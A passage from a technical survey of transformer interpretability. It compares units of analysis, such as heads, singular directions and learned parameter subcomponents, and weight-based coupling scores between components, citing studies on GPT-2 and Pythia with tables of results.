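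The drawback is that the boundary is as wide as the stream, so knowing that two runs communicate through it does not narrow down what they exchange. Layer boundaries also separate components that work together. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token head L4H11 shares a layer with eleven other heads, while the induction heads that use its output are in later layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that a network's mechanisms do not in general correspond to its neurons, heads or layers. They trained a small network to compute 100 functions with two MLP layers of 25 neurons each, and individual functions used neurons from both layers, so a boundary between the layers would split those functions.

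### Heads and MLPs

Most studies of transformers use the architecture's own components as units, either an attention head, with its QK and OV matrices, or an MLP. GPT-2 small has 156 of these, or 37,008 if each MLP neuron counts separately. The architecture already defines these units, so no work is needed to find them, and ablating each of the 156 in turn takes only 156 runs per prompt. Each head also has its own attention pattern, which shows the positions it takes information from.

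A whole head is a misleading unit when it does more than one job. Suppose a head copies names along some directions and marks the start of the text along others. An earlier component P affects only the names the head copies, and a later component Q reads only the marks. The graph contains a path from P to Q through this head, although nothing P writes can reach Q that way. An analyst who traces paths between whole heads will therefore find some channels that do not exist. The opposite error is to study one head in isolation when several do the same job together. Work that divides components further provides evidence of both errors.

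### Directions inside a component

A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The read vectors *v<sub>k</sub>* are orthonormal, as are the write vectors *u<sub>k</sub>*. The singular values σ<sub>*k*</sub> are positive and ordered from largest to smallest. Each part is a rank-one matrix that multiplies its input's component along *v<sub>k</sub>* by σ<sub>*k*</sub> and writes the result along *u<sub>k</sub>*, much like a neuron without the nonlinear function.

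As an example, take a stream with three dimensions and a head whose value vectors have two. Its OV matrix might be

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\4&2&0\\2&4&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\3&3&0\\3&3&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&-1&0\\-1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices on the right are the singular parts, with σ<sub>1</sub> = 6 and σ<sub>2</sub> = 2. The larger part reads the sum of the first two coordinates and writes it equally to the second and third. The smaller part reads their difference and writes it to the second and third with opposite signs. If the head attends to a position whose stream vector is (1, 1, 0), the larger part produces the whole output, (0, 6, 6). For (1, −1, 0), the smaller part produces the whole output, (0, 2, −2). For (1, 0, 0), both parts contribute, and the output is (0, 3, 3) + (0, 1, −1) = (0, 4, 2).

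The same matrix can be split into rank-one parts in other ways. Training may have taught this head to write (0, 4, 2) when the first coordinate is active and (0, 2, 4) when the second is. Those two parts also add up to the matrix. But their write vectors are only about 37 degrees apart, and an SVD requires right angles, so it returns parts that write along the sum and difference of those vectors instead. An SVD also cannot return more parts than the rank of the matrix, which is two here and at most 64 for a head in GPT-2 small. If the head handles three features through overlapping directions, an SVD cannot separate them.

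How independent the parts are depends on the matrix. The parts of an OV matrix add up exactly in the head's output, though they all share one attention pattern. The parts of a QK matrix add up exactly in the attention score, but the softmax then makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of all positions. In an MLP, each neuron applies its nonlinear function to the sum of the contributions from all parts of the input matrix, so the effect of one part depends on the others.

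Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied the decomposition to every head and MLP in GPT-2 small. They first built the bias terms into the matrices, which raises the rank of each OV matrix from 64 to 65. They then gave every singular direction a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks for one task at a time, keeping the model's weights fixed. A direction with mask *m* receives *m* times the true activation plus 1 − *m* times the activation from an altered prompt, except in QK matrices, where the mask scales the direction. Training penalises large masks and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model's predictions, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ.

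| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Choosing a number greater than an earlier one | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

A few directions are enough to approximate the model's behaviour on the two language tasks. The result is less convincing on the number task, where the exact match is only 0.33, although some mismatches may be harmless because many numbers are right answers. The directions with the largest singular values reproduced the predictions much less accurately than the directions the masks selected. An analyst who keeps only the largest parts of each matrix may therefore drop the parts that matter for the predictions.

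The heads with high masks on the name task were mostly those that earlier circuit studies had found, but only a few directions in each were active. In head 9.6, a major contributor to the task, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi describe several subfunctions:

- The seventh direction separates names from actions. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", it takes values near +2.8 on the names and below −4 on "went" and "gave".
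- The 28th direction responds to names wherever they occur, and often more strongly to a first mention. In one prompt "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.
- The top direction responds almost entirely to the first token of the text. Other heads have a similar direction, whatever the task.

Separate jobs like these produce false paths between whole heads. The descriptions rest mainly on which tokens activate a direction, which is weaker evidence than an intervention. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi did intervene in the pronoun task, where changing the strength of directions for "he" and "she" flipped the model's prediction every time. They acknowledge that singular directions are not guaranteed to match real subroutines, and that they analyse each matrix separately. Their method takes little compute, since an SVD needs only the weights, but an analyst has to train new masks for every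 task.

### Directions that interact sparsely

The SVD of a matrix does not depend on which inputs the model receives or what later layers do with the output. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) took both into account when looking for units that would each affect only a few others. Their units are directions in the activations at a given depth.

The method first takes the principal components of the activations, the directions along which they vary most over a dataset. It drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally. For each input, it computes the Jacobian of the next layer's units with respect to these directions, then stacks the Jacobians into one matrix. The right singular vectors of this matrix become the new units. Directions with singular values near zero have almost no effect on the next layer, so the method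 drops them too. It works backwards from the output because each layer's units depend on those of the layer after it.

To measure how strongly unit *j* affects unit *i* in the next layer, Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients:

$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial f_j}\big(\alpha f(x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here *f* is the vector of current units and *F* is the function that computes the next ones. The formula averages the derivative as the activations are scaled up from zero, then multiplies that average by the unit's value. To handle normalisation, the method treats the variance of the stream as a separate unit.

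The method's results on small networks were mixed but encouraging. In five one-layer transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, it left about 3 apparently irrelevant directions after the attention layer, compared with 14 for principal components. Connections were sparser across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. In small image classifiers, 25 connections between each pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. One direction per layer carried most of the distinction between animals and vehicles. Setting it to the average for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent, which is good evidence that the direction has this role.

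On GPT-2 small, the method did not achieve what Bushnaq and colleagues wanted. They could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections while adding less than 0.1 to the loss, but principal components did almost as well. The first four directions tracked the token's position in the text, and most of the others they inspected had no clear meaning. They also found no evidence of modules. The second step took about 24 hours on A100 GPUs, even with only 500 text sequences. In a much smaller language model, TinyStories-1M, the connections in the attention and MLP layers were consistently sparser than with principal components, perhaps because they could use more data. They judged that the same improvement in GPT-2 small would still have been too small for their purposes. They suspect that the basic assumption was wrong, because the method allows no more units than dimensions and language models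 may use more features than that.

### Learned pieces of the weights

Several of the same researchers then looked for units in the weights, with no such limit on their number. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, a unit is a complete set of weights for the whole network, most of them ideally zero. It can therefore span several heads or layers. Training adjusts the units to meet three demands:

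- The units add up to the network's actual weights.
- On each input, a few units are enough to reproduce the output. The method estimates every unit's effect from gradients, adds up only the units with the largest effects, and trains that smaller network to match the original.
- Each unit is simple, with matrices of low rank in as few layers as possible.

The method was tested on networks with known mechanisms. One stored five features in two dimensions, where an SVD could have found at most two parts. The method recovered all five, with directions that closely matched the true ones (an average cosine of 0.998) and lengths about 11 per cent too small. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, and the method found a unit for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. When the neurons were divided between two layers, the method found units that spanned both, but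 more of them mixed two functions.

The method does not extend easily to language models. Every unit needs as much memory as the whole network, the results depend heavily on the training settings, and the gradients only approximate the effect of removing a unit. Stochastic parameter decomposition, published later in 2025, uses smaller pieces and replaces the gradient estimates with actual ablations. Researchers applied it to a single layer of GPT-2 small, but not to a complete language model.

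Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a report from the AI company Goodfire and the research programme MATS, took that step with adversarial parameter decomposition. Its main stages are:

1. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder, *W* = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *U<sub>c</sub>V<sub>c</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup> + Δ. Unlike the parts of an SVD, the subcomponents can outnumber the rows and columns of the matrix, and their directions need not be at right angles.
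2. A second network takes in the model's activations and gives each subcomponent an importance *g<sub>c</sub>* between 0 and 1 at each token position.
3. The method picks a number *r<sub>c</sub>* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by *m<sub>c</sub>* = *g<sub>c</sub>* + (1 − *g<sub>c</sub>*)*r<sub>c</sub>*. A subcomponent of importance 1 always keeps its full strength, one of importance 0.6 keeps at least 60 per cent, and one of importance 0 can have any strength at all.
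4. The model runs with these altered weights, and training penalises the KL divergence from its original output.
5. Further penalties keep the importances low, the remainder small and frequently important subcomponents rare.

Training changes only the subcomponents and the importance network, while the original weights stay fixed. In the stochastic version, the numbers *r<sub>c</sub>* are random. The adversarial version also uses values that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible.

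Removing unimportant subcomponents, fully or partly and in any combination, must preserve the output. This is stricter than requiring the output to stay the same when all of them are removed together. Suppose subcomponent A raises a logit by 5 and B lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test would allow an analyst to ignore both. Removing A alone lowers the logit by 5, so both are important under the stricter rule. The rule also excludes a trivial solution that amounts to a lookup table, in which every training text has its own subcomponent that reproduces the right output and is important only for that text. Turning on several of these subcomponents at once would ruin the output.

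Even this rule can miss a backup. If A does a job and B would take over if A were removed, the method may mark A as important and B as unimportant, because it then tests B only with A present. Finding backups still requires a double ablation like that of Gong and colleagues.

### A small language model in subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with 67 million weights and four layers of six heads each, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, and training left 9,972 of them in use. On average, 205 of these (2.1 per cent) were active at each token position. Doubling or quadrupling the number allowed hardly changed the number in use. The units therefore depend less on the analyst's settings than those of sparse dictionary methods, which tend to split features more finely as the dictionary grows.

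How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which of them run. The table gives the loss (lower is better) and the fraction of the original training compute at which the model first reached that loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
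| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The important subcomponents alone predict about as well as the model did after an eighth of its training. Ablations chosen by an optimiser do far more damage. When it searched for 20 steps for the worst combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents to ablate, the KL divergence was 0.83, rising to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Some sets of "unimportant" subcomponents are therefore jointly essential, and the importance values are reliable only for ablations that an optimiser has not tuned against them. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robustness is possible, but they do not aim for complete robustness, because an optimiser can also exploit random interference from parts that play almost no role.

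The choice of ablation also changes how many units a behaviour seems to need. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents are enough to predict "her" when all the others are off, and they raise its probability to 0.895. But when the others are set to the strengths that most damage the prediction, the same six leave the probability below 0.0005. A search that accounts for this worst case keeps 150 subcomponents, and even these reach only 0.443 under it. The six still form two understandable paths, one that carries information about gender from "princess" and one that predicts a pronoun after "lost".

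The decomposition also shows one behaviour spread over several heads. The query matrices of a layer's six heads are stacked on top of one another, so the write vector *U<sub>c</sub>* of one subcomponent has a slice *U<sub>c</sub><sup>h</sup>* for each head *h*. Leaving out the effect of rotary position embeddings, the attention score in head *h* is

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (V_c^\top x_i)\,\big(U_c^{h\top} U_{c'}^{h}\big)\,(V_{c'}^\top x_j)$$

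where *c* runs over the query subcomponents and *c*′ over the key subcomponents. A pair with large slices in several heads affects the attention of all of them.

In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each important on more than 96 per cent of tokens, favour recent tokens in several heads. One of these heads places about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, so an analyst who works with whole heads would naturally call it the previous-token head. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query subcomponents made little difference. Subtracting the query-key pair's contribution to the attention scores removed this attention in every head that had shown it clearly.

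The heads seem to copy different information from the recent positions, because the subspaces their OV matrices read overlap no more than expected by chance. The evidence for this is weaker than for the shared attention. If this is right, the heads work together to choose a position but separately to copy from it, and no assignment of whole heads to blocks can represent both. Other behaviours are more local. For example, the subcomponents that detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are" act mainly in one head and less in a second.

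The method needs a large importance network, with eight layers, each 2,048 numbers wide. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. The decomposition also yields only pieces of single matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a procedure that joins pieces into larger units, but it considers only which pieces are important at the same token position, so it may miss an induction head, whose query and key act at different positions.

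### Which question each grain can answer

An analyst should use the coarsest units that could give different answers to their question. The table lists a question for each unit size and a check to make before relying on the answer.

| Units | Question they can answer | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of layers | By what depth has the model computed something? | Does the answer change when the boundary moves by one layer? |
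| Heads and MLPs | Which component moves information between two positions, or transforms it at one? | Does ablating several together do more damage than their separate effects predict? |
| Singular directions | Do two readers use the same part of a component's output? | Do the chosen directions beat random ones and the largest ones? |
| Learned subcomponents | Which pieces of the weights does the model need on this input, even across heads? | How much does the output change under the worst ablation of the other pieces? |

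The local interaction basis would also account for which directions at one depth affect which directions at the next, but at present it can do this only for small networks that do not depend on superposition.

For a large pretrained model, whole heads and MLPs are usually the best units to start with, because learning subcomponents still takes too much compute. The analyst can then divide only those heads whose outputs are read by components that respond to different directions. A partition can mix units of different sizes in this way, provided that the parts of each divided matrix still add up to the original.

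## Measuring from the weights which components can communicate

The product *RW* of a reader's input matrix and a writer's output matrix determines what can pass directly from the writer to the reader. To sort components into blocks, an analyst has to reduce each product to a number and compare these numbers across thousands of pairs of components. The product contains only weights, so the analyst can do this without running the model on any text.

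### The coupling coefficient

Elhage and colleagues introduced the usual measure for pairs of attention heads and called it the composition score. Wang extends it to any writer and reader under the name coupling coefficient:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\,\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖<sub>*F*</sub> is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the two norms keeps a head from scoring highly just because its matrices are large. *C* lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 exactly when *RW* = 0. For two neurons, *C* is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the writer's write vector and the reader's read vector.

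When the writer is a head, *W* is its OV matrix. When the reader is a head, *R* depends on which of its inputs the signal enters:

| Type of composition | Reader's matrix *R* | Product *RW* |
|---|---|---|
| Key | *W<sub>QK</sub>* | *W<sub>QK</sub>W<sub>OV</sub>* |
| Query | *W<sub>QK</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup> | *W<sub>QK</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*W<sub>OV</sub>* |
| Value | *W<sub>OV</sub>* of the reader | *W<sub>OV</sub>* of the reader times *W<sub>OV</sub>* of the writer |

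The transpose follows from the attention score *x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*W<sub>QK</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*. The key position *j* is on the right of the matrix, so *W<sub>QK</sub>* acts directly on the writer's output there. The query position *i* is on the left, so the same operation there needs *W<sub>QK</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>. Elhage and colleagues' original formulas put the transpose in the same place, and an analyst who leaves it out computes the key score twice and never the query score. The order of the factors also matters. Moving a factor from one end of the product to the other preserves the trace but changes the Frobenius norm, and Elhage and colleagues had to correct a diagram because their software had done this. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) puts the writer's matrix first, which suits software that stores stream vectors as rows.

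Key composition uses the full *W<sub>QK</sub>* as the reader's matrix because a head may have key directions that its queries never match. A signal along such a direction cannot affect attention. The singular values of *W<sub>QK</sub>* are close to zero in these directions, so the signal adds almost nothing to the score, whereas *W<sub>K</sub>* alone would count it in full. An earlier head can also change the keys and queries at once, since it writes at every position. Wang proves that the score for this combined route never exceeds the key score or the query score, and therefore does not list it separately.

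### The score as a weighted average

A singular value decomposition shows what *C* measures. Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the share of the reader's total squared weight that lies on its *k*-th read direction, which is σ<sub>*k*</sub><sup>2</sup> divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Let *q<sub>l</sub>* be the same share for the writer's *l*-th write direction, and θ<sub>*kl*</sub> the angle between the two directions. Then

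$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l\, \cos^2\theta_{kl}$$

The shares *p* and *q* each sum to one, so *C*² is a weighted average of squared cosines. It is high only if most of the writer's weight lies on the same directions as most of the reader's weight.

Suppose a stream has 768 dimensions. A reader has 90 per cent of its squared weight on direction 1 and 10 per cent on direction 2, and a writer has 80 per cent on direction 1 and 20 per cent on direction 3. The three directions are at right angles, so only direction 1 contributes, and *C*² = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Two unrelated matrices would average 1/768, or about 0.0013. If the writer instead had 20 per cent on direction 1 and 80 per cent on direction 3, *C*² would fall to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The writer would still use the same two directions, but with much less weight on the one it shares with the reader.

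Whole heads score far lower than this even when they match perfectly. If a writer and a reader share the same 64 directions and weight them equally, *C*² is 64 × (1/64)², which is 1/64. Only matrices dominated by a single direction can come close to 1. A pair that couples equally over all 768 dimensions scores exactly the chance value. Wang considers this correct, because such a pair shows no selective alignment. But it also means that a narrow channel gets a higher raw score than an equally well-matched wide one, so an analyst should not compare a head pair's raw score with a neuron pair's.

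### What chance alone would produce

The chance value comes from a null distribution in which the reader and writer keep their singular values while one of them is rotated at random. Averaged over all rotations, the writer's weight spreads evenly over the *d* dimensions. The expected *C*² is therefore exactly 1/*d*, whatever the singular values. The variance does depend on them. In the notation above, Wang's formula becomes

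$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \tfrac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_l q_l^2 - \tfrac1d\Big)$$

and the standardised score of a pair is

$$z = \frac{C^2 - 1/d}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[C^2]}}$$

The standard deviation in the worked example is about 0.0014, so the first version is more than 500 standard deviations above chance and the second is about 130 above.

Real head pairs are less extreme. The pair with writer L4H7 and reader L8H10 in GPT-2 small has *z* = 15.7, while a perfectly orthogonal pair with the same singular values would have *z* = −36, so the pair's *C*² is only about 1.4 times the chance value. A high *z* is therefore good evidence against chance alignment but a poor measure of the connection's strength.

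### A census of seven models

Wang computed *C* for every pair of components connected by a direct path in three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and three sizes of Pythia, the largest with 6.9 billion weights. The pairs fall into 18 classes, such as head to neuron or token embedding to query. GPT-2 small has 633 million pairs, 98 per cent of them between neurons, and Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion pairs.

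Multiplying two 768 × 768 matrices for every pair of heads would be slow, but the numerator can be rearranged. For key composition,

$$\lVert W_{QK}W_{OV}\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(X^\top (W_Q W_Q^\top)\, X\, (W_V W_V^\top)\big), \qquad X = W_K W_O$$

where *W<sub>Q</sub>* and *W<sub>K</sub>* belong to the reader and *W<sub>O</sub>* and *W<sub>V</sub>* to the writer. All the matrices inside the trace are 64 × 64 in GPT-2 small, and the result is exact. The whole map took 15 seconds for that model and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card.

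The table gives the percentage of head pairs at least two standard deviations above chance, followed by the percentage at least two below.

| Model | Key | Query | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160m | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
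| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

In each model, between 70 and 89 per cent of head pairs, averaged over the three types, fall outside the range that chance would usually produce. Wang calls the pairs that score below chance "avoidant" because the writer's directions are closer to a right angle with the reader's than random directions would be.

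In value composition, avoidant pairs outnumber the others in all seven models. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues' finding of little value composition in their small models. Wang does not settle on a cause. A head may work best when it copies what a position originally contained and not what earlier heads have moved there, but the census cannot test this.

The classes also differ by depth. In GPT-2 small (layers numbered from 0), heads and neurons in every layer read the token embedding more than chance predicts, and for neurons the effect grows with depth. The position vectors match the inputs of heads in layers 1 and 2, but nearly all other heads read them less than chance predicts. Heads in layer 0 couple less than chance predicts to heads in layers 1 to 7, but strongly to heads in layers 10 and 11 and to the unembedding. An analyst who assumed that each layer mainly feeds the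 next would miss these long-range connections.

### Neurons with matching directions

Nearly all neuron pairs have absolute cosines close to those expected by chance, but a small minority have much higher ones. Among the 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small, random directions would produce about 14 with an absolute cosine above 0.2. Wang found 140,927. Of these, 2,066 were above 0.5, where essentially none would be expected by chance, and the highest value was 0.89. The other six models have between 376 and 6,001 pairs above 0.5.

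On ordinary text, the activations of these closely matched neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. This shows that the model sometimes uses the neurons together. It is weaker evidence that the earlier neuron drives the later one, since both might respond to the same earlier signal. The absolute value does not show whether the earlier neuron raises or lowers the later one's activation, so an analyst has to check the sign of the cosine.

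There is no comparable test of avoidance for neuron pairs, because two random directions in 768 dimensions are already nearly orthogonal. Even a perfectly orthogonal pair has a *z* of only −0.7.

### Coupling during training

A randomly initialised model has the random orientations that the null distribution assumes. Wang confirmed that such models match chance, with 2 to 3 per cent of head pairs beyond two standard deviations on each side. Pythia's published checkpoints show how the structure develops during training. The table gives these percentages, above and below chance, for Pythia-160m.

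| Training step | Key | Query | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| 16,000 | 58 / 22 | 71 / 15 | 25 / 56 |
| 143,000 (final) | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |

Coupling above chance appears within the first thousand training steps, and most of the avoidance, or coupling below chance, comes later. This order is clearest for keys and queries, because 7 per cent of value pairs were already below chance at step 1,000. In Pythia-2.8B the order holds for all three types. At step 1,000, 56 per cent of that model's value pairs were above chance and none were below. By the end of training, 27 per cent were above and 50 per cent were below.

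Wentworth and MadHatter disagree about whether a network starts with too few channels or too many. The early rise in coupling fits Wentworth's view that training builds channels. The later growth of avoidance fits MadHatter's view, since coupling in many pairs falls below its starting level. Neither result settles the dispute, because *C* describes direct paths between components and the dispute is about how many independent signals travel between distant positions.

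### Selecting edges

The comparison with random rotations is too lenient for choosing edges. Averaged over the three types of composition, 47 per cent of GPT-2 small's head pairs pass *z* ≥ 2, so this test would keep almost half of all possible edges. Training aligns many components with the same directions, so nearly any two trained heads are more aligned with each other than two random matrices are.

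Wang therefore compares each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind. A comparison group contains all pairs with one type of composition and one distance in layers, for example key composition with the writer three layers before the reader. Within each group, the score is

$$z_e = \frac{C_e - \mathrm{med}}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}}$$

where med is the group's median and MAD is the median absolute deviation from it. The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal curve. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would work badly here, because the strongly coupled pairs inflate the spread against which they are then judged. In GPT-2 small they inflated it by up to a factor of five, and 61 per cent of the edges disappeared.

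This empirical null turns each score into a *p*-value, the probability that a typical pair would score at least as high. With thousands of tests, some typical pairs will have small *p*-values by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the damage by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected edges that are false. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

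$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and selects the first *k*. For example, suppose that *q* = 0.05 and the five *p*-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.045 and 0.3. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure selects the first three.

With *q* = 0.05, Wang selected 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate edges between heads in GPT-2 small, or 3.7 per cent. Each of the 9,504 head pairs has three candidate edges, one for each type of composition. If a normal curve describes the typical pairs well, at most about 53 of the selected edges should be false on average. Measuring the spread by the interquartile range instead gave 987 edges, all but one of which were in the original selection, so the choice of spread measure hardly affects the result. In the two larger Pythia models, about 7.6 per cent of candidates passed.

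An edge selected in this way marks a pair that is exceptional for its kind, so the method cannot find a connection that almost all pairs of a kind share. For example, Wang selects no edges from the token embedding because nearly every head reads it. About 6 per cent of head pairs in adjacent layers have at least one edge, compared with 12.5 per cent of pairs eleven layers apart. But the method applies a separate standard to each distance, so the difference shows that distant pairs include more outliers. It does not show whether they couple more strongly overall.

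The selected edges form the graph that Wang divides into communities of heads.

### Recovering connections that researchers already know

The score identifies the link from the previous-token head L4H11 to GPT-2 small's induction heads, but it does worse on the circuit that completes a sentence with the right name. In that circuit, duplicate-token heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and inhibition heads pass this information to mover heads, which then attend less to the repeated name and copy the other one. Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads known to interact in this circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

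Splitting each writer's OV matrix into its singular parts made the connections much clearer. One of the 64 parts of the inhibition head L8H6 scored five standard deviations above the average part when paired with the mover head L9H9, whereas the whole-head score mixes that part with the other 63. The split showed no such outlier between the previous-token head L4H11 and the induction head L5H5, although the whole-matrix score does detect that connection. A likely reason is that the second channel is wider. An inhibition head has to convey little more than which of two names to avoid, while a previous-token head has to convey which of thousands of tokens came before.

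Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, trace the score's weakness to its weighting, which lets a few directions with large singular values dominate. Their alternative compares only the subspaces. If the columns of *U* and *U*′ are orthonormal bases for the directions in which the writer writes and the reader reads, then

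$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2$$

This projection kernel ranges from 0 to 64 for heads in GPT-2 small and is about 5.3 (64²/768) for random subspaces. In the worked example, it equals 1 for both versions of the writer because they share the same single direction with the reader.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how well each measure's top-ranked pairs identify 36 heads with known roles, most of them in the name-completion circuit. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.25 because these 36 are a quarter of the model's heads.

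| Measure | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |

The composition score beats a random ranking only for keys. However, the test is strict because it counts a strong connection between two heads in any other circuit as a mistake, as Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge. They also ranked pairs by raw score, which tends to be higher for pairs in early layers and for pairs far apart. Comparing each pair only with others at the same distance should remove part of that bias, but Wang does not report the same test for the selected edges.

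The choice of measure affects the graph more than the overall agreement between the two measures suggests. Their rank correlation is between 0.84 and 0.89 across all head pairs, but between −0.25 and 0.19 among the pairs that become edges, which are those in the top 3 per cent of either measure. Folding the normalisation into the weights also changes the composition score considerably, so scores are comparable only if the weights were prepared the same way. An edge that appears under both measures is a safer basis for a partition than one that appears under only one.

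### What the weights permit and what an input uses

*C* measures potential communication. If the coordinates of a writer's input *u* were independent, with mean zero and unit variance, the average squared length of the signal *RWu* reaching the reader would be exactly ‖*RW*‖<sub>*F*</sub><sup>2</sup>. Real inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, and the information that a strongly coupled part of a head would carry may never occur in text. Likewise, a neuron whose write vector matches a reader perfectly sends nothing while it is inactive.

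An ablation gives some evidence that the model uses the strongest couplings. Wang ranked all neurons in GPT-2 small by their coupling into the five induction heads, fixed the top 1,000 at their average outputs, and measured how much less the model gained from seeing a random sequence a second time. The gain fell by 19.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for random neurons from the same layers. In Pythia-160m the figures were 37.1 and 5.1 per cent, though the ablation there also made predictions on ordinary text considerably worse. Removing only the top 100 neurons reduced the gain by less than 1 per cent in both models. The ranking therefore identifies a group of neurons that matters, but the coupling of any single neuron predicts little. Wang also sums the couplings of all heads to find two stream directions on which induction depends.

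Conversely, a connection that matters on real inputs can look weak in the weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues report little overlap between the directions that duplicate-token and induction heads write to and the directions that inhibition heads read from through their keys. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) instead ranks the earlier heads by their contributions on 100 actual inputs. For the keys of an inhibition head, a duplicate-token head had a median rank of 4 and appeared in 91 per cent of the traces, and an induction head had a median rank of 5 and appeared in 93 per cent. A few directions can carry an important signal even if the two subspaces hardly overlap as a whole.

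An analyst has to work from activations to find what a head uses on one prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) starts from one head attending from one token to another and looks for the few earlier contributions that caused it. Each contribution is a component's output within a particular subspace, and the method measures its effect on the attention weight after the softmax. *C* omits the softmax and the nonlinear function in each neuron. It also covers only direct paths, so two heads that communicate through an MLP may score no better than chance.

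*C* also leaves out the division by the stream's spread σ(*x*). This omission does less harm because the division rescales everything a reader receives at a position by the same factor, so it cannot change which writer ranks highest for that reader.

All the models in these censuses are small or old by current standards. Many recent language models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this sharing produces many ties when they look for the heads that receive most from earlier heads, and they omitted that analysis for the one such model they studied, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. For such models, an analyst could score the shared key and value weights once per group and score each head's queries separately.

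## Grouping components into blocks and testing the groups

Once an analyst has a graph of components, they sort the components into blocks. Community detection algorithms search for groups whose members have many links to one another and few to the rest of the graph. These algorithms return groups for any graph, even a random one, so the analyst also needs evidence that the model's computation depends on those groups.

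### The modularity score

Many of these algorithms rate a division by its modularity, *Q*. As Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, write it,

$$Q = \sum_s \left(e_s - a_s^2\right)$$

where *e<sub>s</sub>* is the fraction of all links that lie inside group *s*, and *a<sub>s</sub>* is the fraction of all link ends that belong to its members. If link ends paired up at random, a fraction *a<sub>s</sub>*² of the links would fall inside the group. *Q* is therefore the share of links inside groups minus the share that chance would put there.

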